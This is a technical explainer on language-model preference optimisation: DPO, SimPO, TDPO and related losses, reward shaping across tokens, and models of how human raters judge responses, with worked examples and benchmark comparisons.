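The substantive assumption is that raters choose between responses by the total reward of their tokens. Suppose one response has ten tokens with a reward of 0.1 each and another has five tokens with a reward of 0.15 each. The totals are 1 and 0.75, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the longer response a 0.562 probability of being preferred. If raters judge by the average instead, the averages are 0.1 and 0.15 and the probability falls to 0.488, so the shorter response becomes the more likely choice even though the token rewards are the same.

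DPO can fit the second rater too, because an average is also a single number for each response. The last token can have a reward of 0.1 in one response and 0.15 in the other, and the loss stays the same. It would be a mistake to treat the original per-token values of 0.1 and 0.15 as the rewards whose total the policy is maximising.

Some methods build the average into the loss instead. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, without a reference model. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the averages for the winner and the loser, the loss for one pair is

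$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)-m\big)$$

where $m>0$ is a margin by which the winner's scaled average should exceed the loser's.

Meng and colleagues divide the summed log-probability by length because log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the sum. Ten tokens with probability 0.8 each have a summed log-probability of −2.231, while five tokens with probability 0.7 each have −1.783. The shorter response has the higher sum even though the model gives each of its tokens a lower probability. The longer response has the higher average, at −0.223 compared with −0.357. Meng and colleagues argue that if the winner is longer, training on the sum forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences. When they removed the division by length from their loss, the model tended to write longer, lower-quality responses.

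That argument is about sums of log-probabilities and applies less directly to DPO. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length. Each token's log-ratio can therefore be positive or negative, so a longer response doesn't automatically have a lower total.

Meng and colleagues also want the training score to match the quantity that guides generation, which doesn't involve a reference model. After DPO training, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same motivation, describing SimPO's reward ranking as aligned with the likelihood ranking at generation time. SimPO's reward ranks responses by average log-probability, as some search methods do. Ordinary sampling, however, draws a response with its total probability, which is 0.107 for the ten-token response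 above and 0.168 for the five-token one.

Dividing by length also breaks the derivation of DPO. If the summed reward equation from the soft-optimal derivation is divided by $T$, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)=\frac{V^*(x)}{T}+\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term on the right no longer cancels when the two responses have different lengths. If the prompt's soft value is 0.5 in the example with ten and five tokens, the scaled log-ratios total 0.5 and 0.25, so both average 0.05. These averages predict a tie, whereas the average rewards favour the shorter response. SimPO also drops the reference model, so the case for it depends on experiments.

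Those experiments favoured SimPO over DPO. Meng and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, an automated test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and adjusted the win rates for length. When they started from a base version of Mistral 7B, the win rate was 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. When they started from an instruction-tuned version, it was 26.8% for DPO and 32.1% for SimPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because SimPO also removes the reference model and adds a margin. RRHF, an earlier ranking loss that also uses average log-probabilities, scored below DPO in both settings, at 11.6% and 25.3%.

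R-DPO, another method in the same comparison, corrects for length but still sums over tokens. It adds $\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|$ inside the logistic function, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. This term follows if raters judge by $r(x,y)$ but the policy should maximise $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, which removes the raters' preference for length. Solving for $r$ gives the usual log-ratio plus $\alpha$ per token, and the term that depends only on the prompt still cancels. R-DPO scored 17.4% and 27.3%.

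### Different prompts, unfinished text and discounting

The remaining assumptions about the text each remove something from the preference formula. For any stretch of text that runs from prefix $s_1$ to prefix $s_{T+1}$, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{T+1})-V^*(s_1)$$

The last term cancels when the two responses share a prompt. Suppose instead that a rater compares responses to two different prompts, with soft values of 0.2 and 0.8, and that both responses have a reward of 1. The rater should be indifferent, but the scaled log-ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, which would give the first response a 0.646 probability of being preferred.

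The value after the last token is zero only if the response is finished. In the yes-or-no example with $\beta=0.5$, neither the unfinished text "Yes" nor the complete answer "No." has earned any reward, so a rater who adds up the reward so far has no preference between them. But their scaled log-ratios, 0.470 and −0.247, give "Yes" a 0.672 probability of being preferred. The difference between the log-ratios, 0.717, is the soft value of the prefix "Yes". Cutting off long responses at a maximum length can produce such comparisons.

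Discounting changes the formula in another way. Let $\gamma$ be a discount factor that applies to both rewards and penalties. The values still telescope, but the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)=V^*(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The right-hand side now weights the token log-ratios unequally, so they no longer add up to the log-ratio of the complete response. With $\gamma=0.99$, the hundredth token counts 0.37 times as much as the first. We can't tell from preferences whether raters discount, because larger rewards for later tokens would exactly offset the discount. But choosing to discount still changes which policy minimises the loss.

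The equation above also fails when the next prefix is uncertain, as in the earlier example of a tool with random output.

### Choices that follow the totals

Preference data can contradict the Bradley-Terry model, but not additivity. Under the model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards, so the log-odds add across comparisons. If raters prefer a first response to a second with probability 0.731, and the second to a third with probability 0.731, the model predicts that they prefer the first to the third with probability 0.881. If they instead prefer the third to the first, no reward function fits, however it divides reward among tokens.

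The model also works only if raters are inconsistent, because only the frequency of their disagreement shows how large a difference in reward is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, but would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, which would make the gamble worse than the safe action.

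The same problem arises with deterministic transitions once there is a KL penalty. If the reward of AA were 10 instead of 2, raters who never made mistakes would give the same verdicts, but the soft-optimal policy would start with A 99.98% of the time instead of 60.7%. On data from such raters, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so it has no finite optimum.

Finally, the loss replaces the optimal policy with the trained one. Any policy is optimal for the reward that its own log-ratios imply, but that reward may not agree with the raters', even if the policy fits the recorded verdicts perfectly. Suppose the data compare only AA with AB. The first token's log-ratio cancels, so the policy fits the data perfectly if it follows the first A with a second A with probability 0.881. The probability of starting with A could be 0.01 or 0.99 without affecting the loss.

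### Moving reward from one token to another

Even unlimited comparisons of complete responses would leave the token rewards undetermined. The reason is a result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999 on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. As *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states it, adding a reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ does not change the optimal policy, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. The function $\Phi$ is called the potential, by analogy with physics. An agent gains reward by moving to a state of higher potential and loses it by moving back to a state of lower potential.

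With no discount, this is the rule from the first section for moving reward between tokens. It leaves every preference unchanged as long as finished responses have a potential of zero. The table shows three ways to assign rewards in the two-token example. All three give a total of 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 each for BA and BB.

| Token | Reward, first assignment | Reward, second assignment | Reward, third assignment | Soft-optimal log-ratio |
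|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.194 |
| A after A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.566 |
| B after A | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1.434 |
| B at the start | 0 | 1 | 4 | −0.240 |
| A after B | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B after B | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The log-ratios are the same for every assignment. In the third, the immediate reward is −3 for starting with A and 4 for starting with B, yet the policy still favours starting with A. This is because the soft value is now 4.434 after A and −3 after B. Adding the immediate reward gives 1.434 for A and 1 for B, the same as when all the reward comes at the end.

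The general proof works backwards from the end of a response to show that shaping changes the soft values from $V^*(s)$ to $V^*(s)-\Phi(s)$. A token's scaled log-ratio is its reward plus the change in soft value. Shaping adds the change in potential to the first term and subtracts it from the second, so the log-ratio stays the same. The one-step policy of Zeng and colleagues doesn't change either, because shaping lowers all the reference model's Q-values after a prefix by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Both the log-ratios and the KL terms in TDPO's formula therefore stay the same.

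For text, potentials describe all of the ambiguity. Suppose the totals of two token reward functions differ by the same constant for every response to a prompt. Summing the differences between their token rewards up to each prefix, then subtracting the constant, gives a potential that is zero for finished responses and converts one function into the other. This works because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. Each unfinished prefix therefore contributes one free number. The example has six token rewards and three unfinished prefixes (the prompt, A and B), so preferences between complete responses can determine only three quantities.

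Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ by a potential as equivalent. Their Theorem 1 shows that log-ratios can express any Bradley-Terry preferences over summed rewards. In each equivalence class, the log-ratio reward is the member obtained by shaping with the potential $V^*$, and this member has zero soft value at every prefix. Shaping by the reference value instead gives TDPO's terms, whose average under the reference model is zero. A third member puts all the reward on the last token. All three explain the same preferences, so a low DPO loss is not evidence that raters attached reward to the tokens with high log-ratios.

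One member can still be preferable for practical reasons. Knox and colleagues note that Ng and his co-authors singled out the optimal value function as a particularly desirable potential. After shaping with that potential, the immediate rewards contain all the information an agent needs to choose its next action, which makes learning easier. This does not show where the reward originally came from.

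### Bonuses that change the total

Without the condition that finished responses have zero potential, an added reward can change the preference between two responses. Rafailov and colleagues leave this condition out of their definition of equivalence, although their theorem sets the value of terminal states to zero. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for every token has the required form if the potential is 0.1 times the number of tokens so far. But that potential is not zero at the end and depends on the response's length. A ten-token response would gain 1 and a five-token response only 0.5, which changes the preference between them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses per step can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of a task.

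*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that if raters only compare segments of equal length by summed reward, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change their preferences. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, the same preferences would also fit a reward of +1 per step, which would teach the agent to avoid the goal. Comparing complete responses of different lengths rules out this mistake, because the constant then changes their totals by different amounts.

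*RED* deliberately uses the freedom to move reward between tokens. Its potential is the reward model's score for an unfinished response, and the token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but Li and colleagues report that the method improved reinforcement learning on question answering with three language models. On the same task, a rival method that divided the reward according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than leaving all of it at the end. How easily a policy learns can therefore depend on how reward is assigned to tokens, which preferences don't determine.

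Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, call it "ill-posed" to derive token rewards directly from a single score for the response. They argue that raters judge sentences or other units of meaning, and that very fine divisions amplify noise in the reward. Their method divides the score first among sentences, then among each sentence's tokens. Sentences may be a more stable unit for training, but response totals don't determine sentence rewards either, because a potential can move reward from one sentence to the next without changing the total.

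One way to estimate a sentence's influence is to replace it with alternatives and record how the reward model's score changes. These comparisons give information about complete responses, but the effects of separate replacements need not add up to the effect of making them together. Suppose that in the response AA, replacing the first A with B lowers the reward by 1, replacing the second lowers it by 2, and replacing both lowers it by only 1. A method that assigns separate credit to the two tokens has to choose a rule for dividing their joint effect.

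### Do people judge by summed reward or by regret?

Comparisons of unfinished text could reveal more about token rewards if raters judged the text by the reward accumulated so far, but it is doubtful that people judge this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this assumption against the regret model, in which preferences depend on the quality of each decision instead.

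The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions gave the rewards and penalties in dollars: reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Squares could also contain coins worth $1 or roadblocks that cost $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short route segments. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

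Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate both the summed reward and the regret of every segment. They fitted a scale factor for each model and tested its predictions on held-out answers:

| Preference model | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Both models beat guessing, and regret predicted the answers better. The losses correspond to probabilities for the recorded answer of roughly 0.50 for guessing, 0.54 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, so much of the variation remained unexplained. In a separate test limited to pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

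With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model also led to a near-optimal driving policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than a random policy without it.

A later experiment suggests that which model fits better depends partly on how researchers ask for preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer participants towards a chosen model without changing the rewards. Showing participants the calculated regret or summed reward brought their answers close to the corresponding model, as did training them to use that model. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant only for some models and settings.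 When participants applied their training to a new task, their answers did not conform to one of the models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the new task may have been too tiring.

### How far TDPO's equivalence with regret goes

Zeng and colleagues claim that summed reward and regret are equivalent. This equivalence covers only finished responses to the same prompt, where the result of adding each token is not random. It does not show that people judge each token by its advantage.

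The two-token example makes the limit visible. For the complete responses AA and BA, summed rewards, regret, the reference model's advantages and the soft-optimal log-ratios all differ by 1, so all four predict a preference of 0.731 for AA. If raters see only the first token, the predictions separate:

| What the rater compares | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
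| Summed reward, first assignment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summed reward, third assignment | −3 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Negative regret | 0 | −1 | 0.731 |
| Reference model's advantage | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Soft-optimal log-ratio | 0.194 | −0.240 | 0.607 |

How rewards are assigned to tokens affects the summed reward but not the advantages. If raters judge by regret, therefore, even comparisons of unfinished text can't recover the original token rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that regret-based preferences identify the set of optimal policies, which is weaker than identifying the reward itself.

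The models can also predict different preferences when outcomes are random. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.05. Its average return is −0.5, so buying it has a regret of 0.5 whether or not it wins. A rater who judges by summed reward prefers buying a winning ticket, which returns 9 after its cost, to not buying, but one who judges by regret prefers not buying.

Conversations can violate both conditions at once, because a reply may end while the exchange continues and nobody knows what the user will write next. A clarifying question may earn little reward itself but lead to a much better answer later. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems learned a reward for each reply and then trained the model as if nothing followed it. This amounts to a discount factor of zero between replies, which they call an "unexplained decision".

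They propose a different interpretation of the same algorithm. If raters already consider where the conversation is heading, the learned score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is optimal without any assumption about discounting. Their delivery-grid data make this plausible but don't test it on conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most preference training for language models still concerns single replies, where the choice between the two models makes little difference.

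## Computing the loss and testing whether the KL term helps

In both DPO and TDPO, the training program runs the policy and the reference model on both responses in each preference pair and collects the logits at every position. TDPO uses more of those numbers than DPO, and published experiments give conflicting results on whether the extra calculation produces a better model.

### From logits to a loss

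The program gets from the logits to the loss in seven steps:

1. It matches the logits at each position with the token at the next position, because a network's output after a prefix predicts the token that follows.
2. It applies the log-softmax, which gives the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary.
3. It picks out the log-probability of the recorded token, meaning the one that the dataset contains at that point, and subtracts the reference model's figure from the policy's. The result is the token log-ratio.
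4. For TDPO only, it calculates the forward KL at each position, $\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\big]$, where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary.
5. It sets the terms to zero at prompt positions and at padding, the filler that brings all the texts in a batch to the same length.
6. It adds up the remaining terms of each response, which gives a total log-ratio $L$ and, for TDPO, a sequential KL $K$.
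7. It combines the totals into a margin $m$ and takes $-\log\sigma(m)$ as the loss for the pair.

With $w$ for the preferred response and $l$ for the rejected one, the margins are

$$m_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\,(L_w-L_l),\qquad m_{\mathrm{TDPO1}}=\beta\,\big[(L_w+K_w)-(L_l+K_l)\big]$$

The second margin is used in the loss that Zeng and colleagues call TDPO1. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences under their Theorem 4.5, with the trainable policy in place of the one-step policy. The program averages the loss over the batch.

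In the yes-or-no example with $\beta=0.5$, suppose the policy is already the one-step policy and the rater preferred "Yes." to "No." The DPO margin of 0.783 gives a loss of 0.376, and the TDPO1 margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.313.

TDPO takes more computation than DPO. DPO needs one reference log-probability per recorded token, which a program can calculate once and store. TDPO needs the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. *TokenRatio* reports that training on the same four H100 processors with the same batch size took 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO and 2 hours 29 minutes for TDPO, a third longer.

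One version of the method in *TokenRatio* replaces the sum over the vocabulary with an estimate from a single token. If $r$ is the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference model's, the estimate is $(r-1)-\log r$. For the earlier distributions of 0.5 and 0.5 (reference) and 0.8 and 0.2 (policy), it is 0.130 for the first token and 0.316 for the second. Their average is 0.223, the exact forward KL. The estimate works only if the token is sampled from the reference model. If a program used the recorded token for both the estimate and the log-ratio, the two logarithms would cancel, leaving $r-1$, which is a different loss.

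### A missing sum in the printed code

The PyTorch listing in Zeng and colleagues' appendix subtracts the rejected response's terms from the preferred response's terms position by position, applies the log-logistic function to each difference and returns a separate loss for every position. It has no mask and does not sum over positions.

The order of these operations changes the loss. In the example, the TDPO terms are 0.4 and 0.5 for "Yes." and −0.1 and 0 for "No.", so the difference is 0.5 at both positions. Adding the differences first gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. The printed code would instead return two losses of 0.474, each corresponding to a preference probability of 0.622. It would treat a single preference between two responses as separate preferences between pairs of tokens that have only their position in common.

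The paper's equations and pseudocode both use totals for each response, so the listing appears to be incomplete. The README for *Token-importance Direct Preference Optimization (TIDPO)*, a later codebase for a related method, supports this reading. Written by the GitHub user gracefulning, it gives the TDPO loss with log-ratios summed over the tokens of each response and an aggregated KL term, inside a single log-logistic function. Ning Yang and Guoqing Liu co-wrote both the TDPO paper and the paper that accompanies the TIDPO codebase. Anyone who copies the printed function would need to add the mask and the sum.

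### How each loss moves the logits

The derivatives with respect to the policy's logits show what the KL term does during training. After prefix $s$, let $z_b$ be the logit of token $b$ and let $a$ be the recorded token. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_b}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\mathbf{1}[b=a]-\pi_\theta(b\mid s)$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_b}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\pi_\theta(b\mid s)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid s)$$

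where $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other token. Adding the two derivatives removes the policy's probabilities and leaves

$$\mathbf{1}[b=a]-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid s)$$

The cancellation occurs because the log-ratio and the KL both contain the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum, with opposite signs. If $\Delta_b$ is the policy's logit for token $b$ minus the reference model's, the log-ratio plus the KL is simply

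$$\Delta_a-\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid s)\,\Delta_b$$

This expression is linear in the logits, so its slope is the same however confident the policy becomes.

Training multiplies these derivatives by $\beta\sigma(-m)$, with a plus sign for the preferred response and a minus sign for the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong ranking, so both methods make smaller updates once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin.

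The table omits that shared factor and shows the push on the recorded token's own logit when the token's reference probability is 0.2. The last column is for TDPO2, the second version of the loss.

| Response containing the token | Policy probability | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Preferred | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
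| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.8 | −0.895 |

DPO almost stops pushing up a preferred token once the policy is nearly certain of it, but pushes a rejected token down harder as its probability falls. This difference may explain an observation that motivated TDPO. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on film reviews, the sequential KL grew much faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones.

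TDPO1's push on a token stays the same size throughout training, and it is smaller for tokens that the reference model gives a higher probability. If the reference model gives a rejected token a probability of 0.9, the size of TDPO1's downward push is always 0.1. DPO's push also starts at 0.1, but it grows to 0.99 when the token's probability has fallen to 0.01. TDPO1 therefore suppresses the many routine tokens in a rejected response, such as the second half of a word, less than DPO does.

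When DPO lowers a rejected token's logit, it raises the other logits in proportion to the policy's current probabilities, which favours tokens the policy already prefers. TDPO1 instead raises them in proportion to the reference model's probabilities.

None of this applies at the prefix where the two responses diverge, because the preferred token $a$ and the rejected token $b$ follow the same text there, so the policy's probabilities cancel in DPO as well. Both losses push the logit of $a$ up by 1 and the logit of $b$ down by 1, and leave the other logits alone. DPO and TDPO1 also make identical first updates if training starts from the reference model, because the derivative of the KL is then zero. The KL term becomes important only as the policy moves away from the reference model.

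### The second version of TDPO

In TDPO1, a larger KL along the preferred response raises that response's score, so training can raise the score without making the response more likely. Suppose the reference model gives each of three tokens a probability of one third, and the preferred response contains the first. If the policy leaves the first logit unchanged, raises the second by 3 and lowers the third by 6, the first token's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.047. Its log-ratio is −1.950, but the forward KL is 2.950, so the token's TDPO1 term rises from 0 to 1.

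Zeng and colleagues observe that the gradient of TDPO1 tends to increase the KL along preferred responses, which speeds up training at the expense of stability. TDPO2 changes the loss to prevent this. Its margin is

$$m_{\mathrm{TDPO2}}=\beta\,\Big[(L_w-L_l)-\alpha\big(K_l-\mathrm{sg}(K_w)\big)\Big]$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the value of $K_w$ but makes the training program treat it as constant. The weight $\alpha$ scales the KL difference, and Zeng and colleagues use 0.5 unless they specify otherwise. At $\alpha=0$, the loss equals DPO's. In the yes-or-no example, the TDPO2 margin at $\alpha=0.5$ is 0.892 and the loss is 0.344, both between the figures for DPO and TDPO1.

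For a preferred response, TDPO2 pushes the logits as DPO does. For a rejected response, the push has the opposite sign to

$$\mathbf{1}[b=a]-(1-\alpha)\,\pi_\theta(b\mid s)-\alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid s)$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, this is halfway between the derivatives for DPO and TDPO1.

TDPO2 is no longer the likelihood that the theorem implies. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 changes the predicted preference probability. Even at $\alpha=1$, where the value of the loss equals that of TDPO1, the stop-gradient changes where training ends up. To see this, suppose that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability $p$, and that the policy already predicts $p$ exactly. Under DPO or TDPO1, the updates from the two possible verdicts then cancel on average. Under TDPO2, each verdict blocks the gradient of a different KL term, so the average gradient of the loss is

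$$\alpha\beta\,p(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\,(K_1+K_2)$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it reduces the KL along both responses even though the predicted preference is already correct. TDPO2 therefore actually penalises departures from the reference model, unlike TDPO1. For a given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the penalty is strongest when raters are evenly divided and is zero when they all agree.

The stop-gradient also affects text that the two responses share. The KL values of shared prefixes still cancel in the margin, but only the rejected response's copy has a gradient, so training pulls the policy towards the reference model there too. The mask in step 5 is therefore essential under TDPO2, because leaving the prompt unmasked adds a penalty on the policy's predictions within it. Omitting the mask has no effect under DPO and TDPO1, where the prompt's terms cancel completely.

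### Why preferred responses can become less probable

According to the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's software library for this kind of training, DPO typically widens the margin by lowering the probability of rejected responses rather than raising that of preferred ones.

Preferred responses often lose probability too, and the forward KL only partly explains this. As described earlier, the average log-ratio under the reference model is minus the forward KL, so the preferred responses' average log-probability falls if the reference model reproduces their distribution. But an average can fall while many of its members rise. If two tokens each have a reference probability of 0.5 and their policy probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the log-ratios are 0.683 and −3.912. These average −1.614, even though half the tokens that the reference model generates have become almost twice as likely. The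 identity also holds for any change to the policy, whatever the loss, so it can't be used to predict which responses will lose probability. And if the reference model also generates many responses unlike the preferred ones, the policy can move probability from those to the preferred responses.

A second explanation concerns weights that affect both responses. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights. A small DPO update moves the weights in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so the changes in log-probability are proportional to

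$$\text{preferred: } \|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

The margin's change is proportional to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less probable whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if a model has two weights, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected response's by −3 (in units of the step size), so the margin grows by 2 while both responses become less probable. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this kind of coupling *gradient entanglement*.

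The second account doesn't require the reference model to match the preferred responses, and it makes a prediction for each pair. But it covers only small steps, and training programs usually rescale gradients before applying them.

### The 2024 experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested both versions of TDPO in three settings. In the first, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset with positive sentiment. They started from a version already fine-tuned on the reviews and used a separate sentiment classifier to supply the reward. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO, evaluated the models during training and plotted average reward against average sequential KL.

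At a given divergence, TDPO1 earned more reward than DPO, and TDPO2 earned more than TDPO1. TDPO2 also kept the KL more even between preferred and rejected responses. TDPO1 controlled the KL less well because the KL along preferred responses increased, as the derivatives suggest. With $\alpha$ set to 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, higher values made the reward harder to optimise, as one would expect from a stronger pull towards the reference model.

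The second experiment used the Anthropic HH dataset, which contains preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers to make the reference model, then trained it with four losses. The fourth was f-DPO with a forward KL penalty. They measured the "accuracy" of generated responses relative to the preferred answers in the test set, and estimated diversity from the predictive entropy of 25 sampled responses.

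| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO1, the version that follows from the theorem, was only 0.65 points more accurate than DPO. TDPO2 was 7.9 points more accurate than DPO, so most of its gain must come from the stop-gradient, the choice of $\alpha$ or variation between runs, for which the paper reports no error bars. The entropy results are clearer evidence that the KL term helps, because both versions had far higher entropy than DPO. TDPO1 also had almost the same entropy as f-DPO and was 5.4 points more accurate.

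When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half the comparisons at a sampling temperature of 0.75.

The third setting was MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions in eight areas, including writing and mathematics. GPT-4 again judged the responses, which came from the models trained on Anthropic HH. TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the fine-tuned starting model, DPO, TDPO1 and a model trained by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

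### Smaller models with a wider range of settings

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO and both versions of TDPO as baselines for a method that gives tokens unequal weights. Jun Wang co-wrote both this paper and the TDPO paper, so the comparison is not fully independent.

They repeated the film-review experiment with GPT-2 Large. To make preference pairs, they sampled two continuations of each opening and ranked them with a sentiment classifier. They varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 20, which shows the trade-off between reward and divergence much more fully than a single setting would. TDPO1 allowed larger divergences and reached higher rewards. TDPO2, with $\alpha=0.7$, allowed slightly more divergence than TDPO1 but did not reach higher rewards. The result supports the claim that TDPO1 helps, but not Zeng and colleagues' finding that TDPO2 improves on it.

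Christopoulou and colleagues also trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic HH and tested it on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tests. In another experiment, they used StarCoder-1B, a code-writing model, with pairs of programs in which the preferred one passed all its tests and the rejected one failed. The table gives the leaderboard average and the percentages of programming problems solved by a single sampled program and by at least one of 100.

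| Test | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 5.74 | 5.71 | 5.32 |
| HumanEval, 1 program | 14.61 | 14.46 | 13.30 |
| HumanEval, 100 programs | 46.34 | 46.34 | 45.73 |
| MBPP, 1 program | 21.36 | 21.58 | 19.93 |
| MBPP, 100 programs | 62.40 | 61.60 | 62.00 |

TDPO1 and DPO score about the same throughout, and TDPO2 usually scores slightly lower. If TDPO2's programs were more varied and just as good, it should solve more problems than DPO with 100 samples, but it didn't on either test.

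The leaderboard results are weak evidence about preferences, because the model fine-tuned on the preferred answers scored 7.22, higher than any model trained with a preference method, and most of the individual scores were close to zero. TDPO2 scored lower than DPO overall because of the two measures of instruction following, on which it scored 18.47 to DPO's 21.46 and 8.32 to DPO's 10.54. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, TDPO2 scored higher, with 5.87 to DPO's 3.77.

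The KL term in this paper is also in some doubt. Christopoulou and colleagues state that their loss becomes TDPO when every token weight is 1. As printed, however, their loss subtracts the reverse KL of the preferred response and adds that of the rejected one, whereas TDPO1 uses the forward KL with the opposite signs. If they used the printed term in their TDPO baselines, they tested a different loss from TDPO.

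### Larger models and a conflict over diversity

*TokenRatio* compared the methods on larger models two years after the TDPO paper. It trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions and ranked answers. It then tested the models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | DPO | TDPO |
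|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, average of six | 55.59 | 59.30 | 58.41 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 18.49 | 34.87 | 28.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, average of six | 63.82 | 66.24 | 67.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 68.67 | 74.20 | 75.10 |

On Mistral, TDPO scores lower than DPO overall only because of the mathematics problems. On the other five benchmarks, TDPO averages 64.4 and DPO 64.2. On Llama, TDPO scores higher on all six, though several of the differences are smaller than the standard errors. Those errors reflect the limited number of test questions but not variation between training runs, so a gap on one benchmark could still depend on the run.

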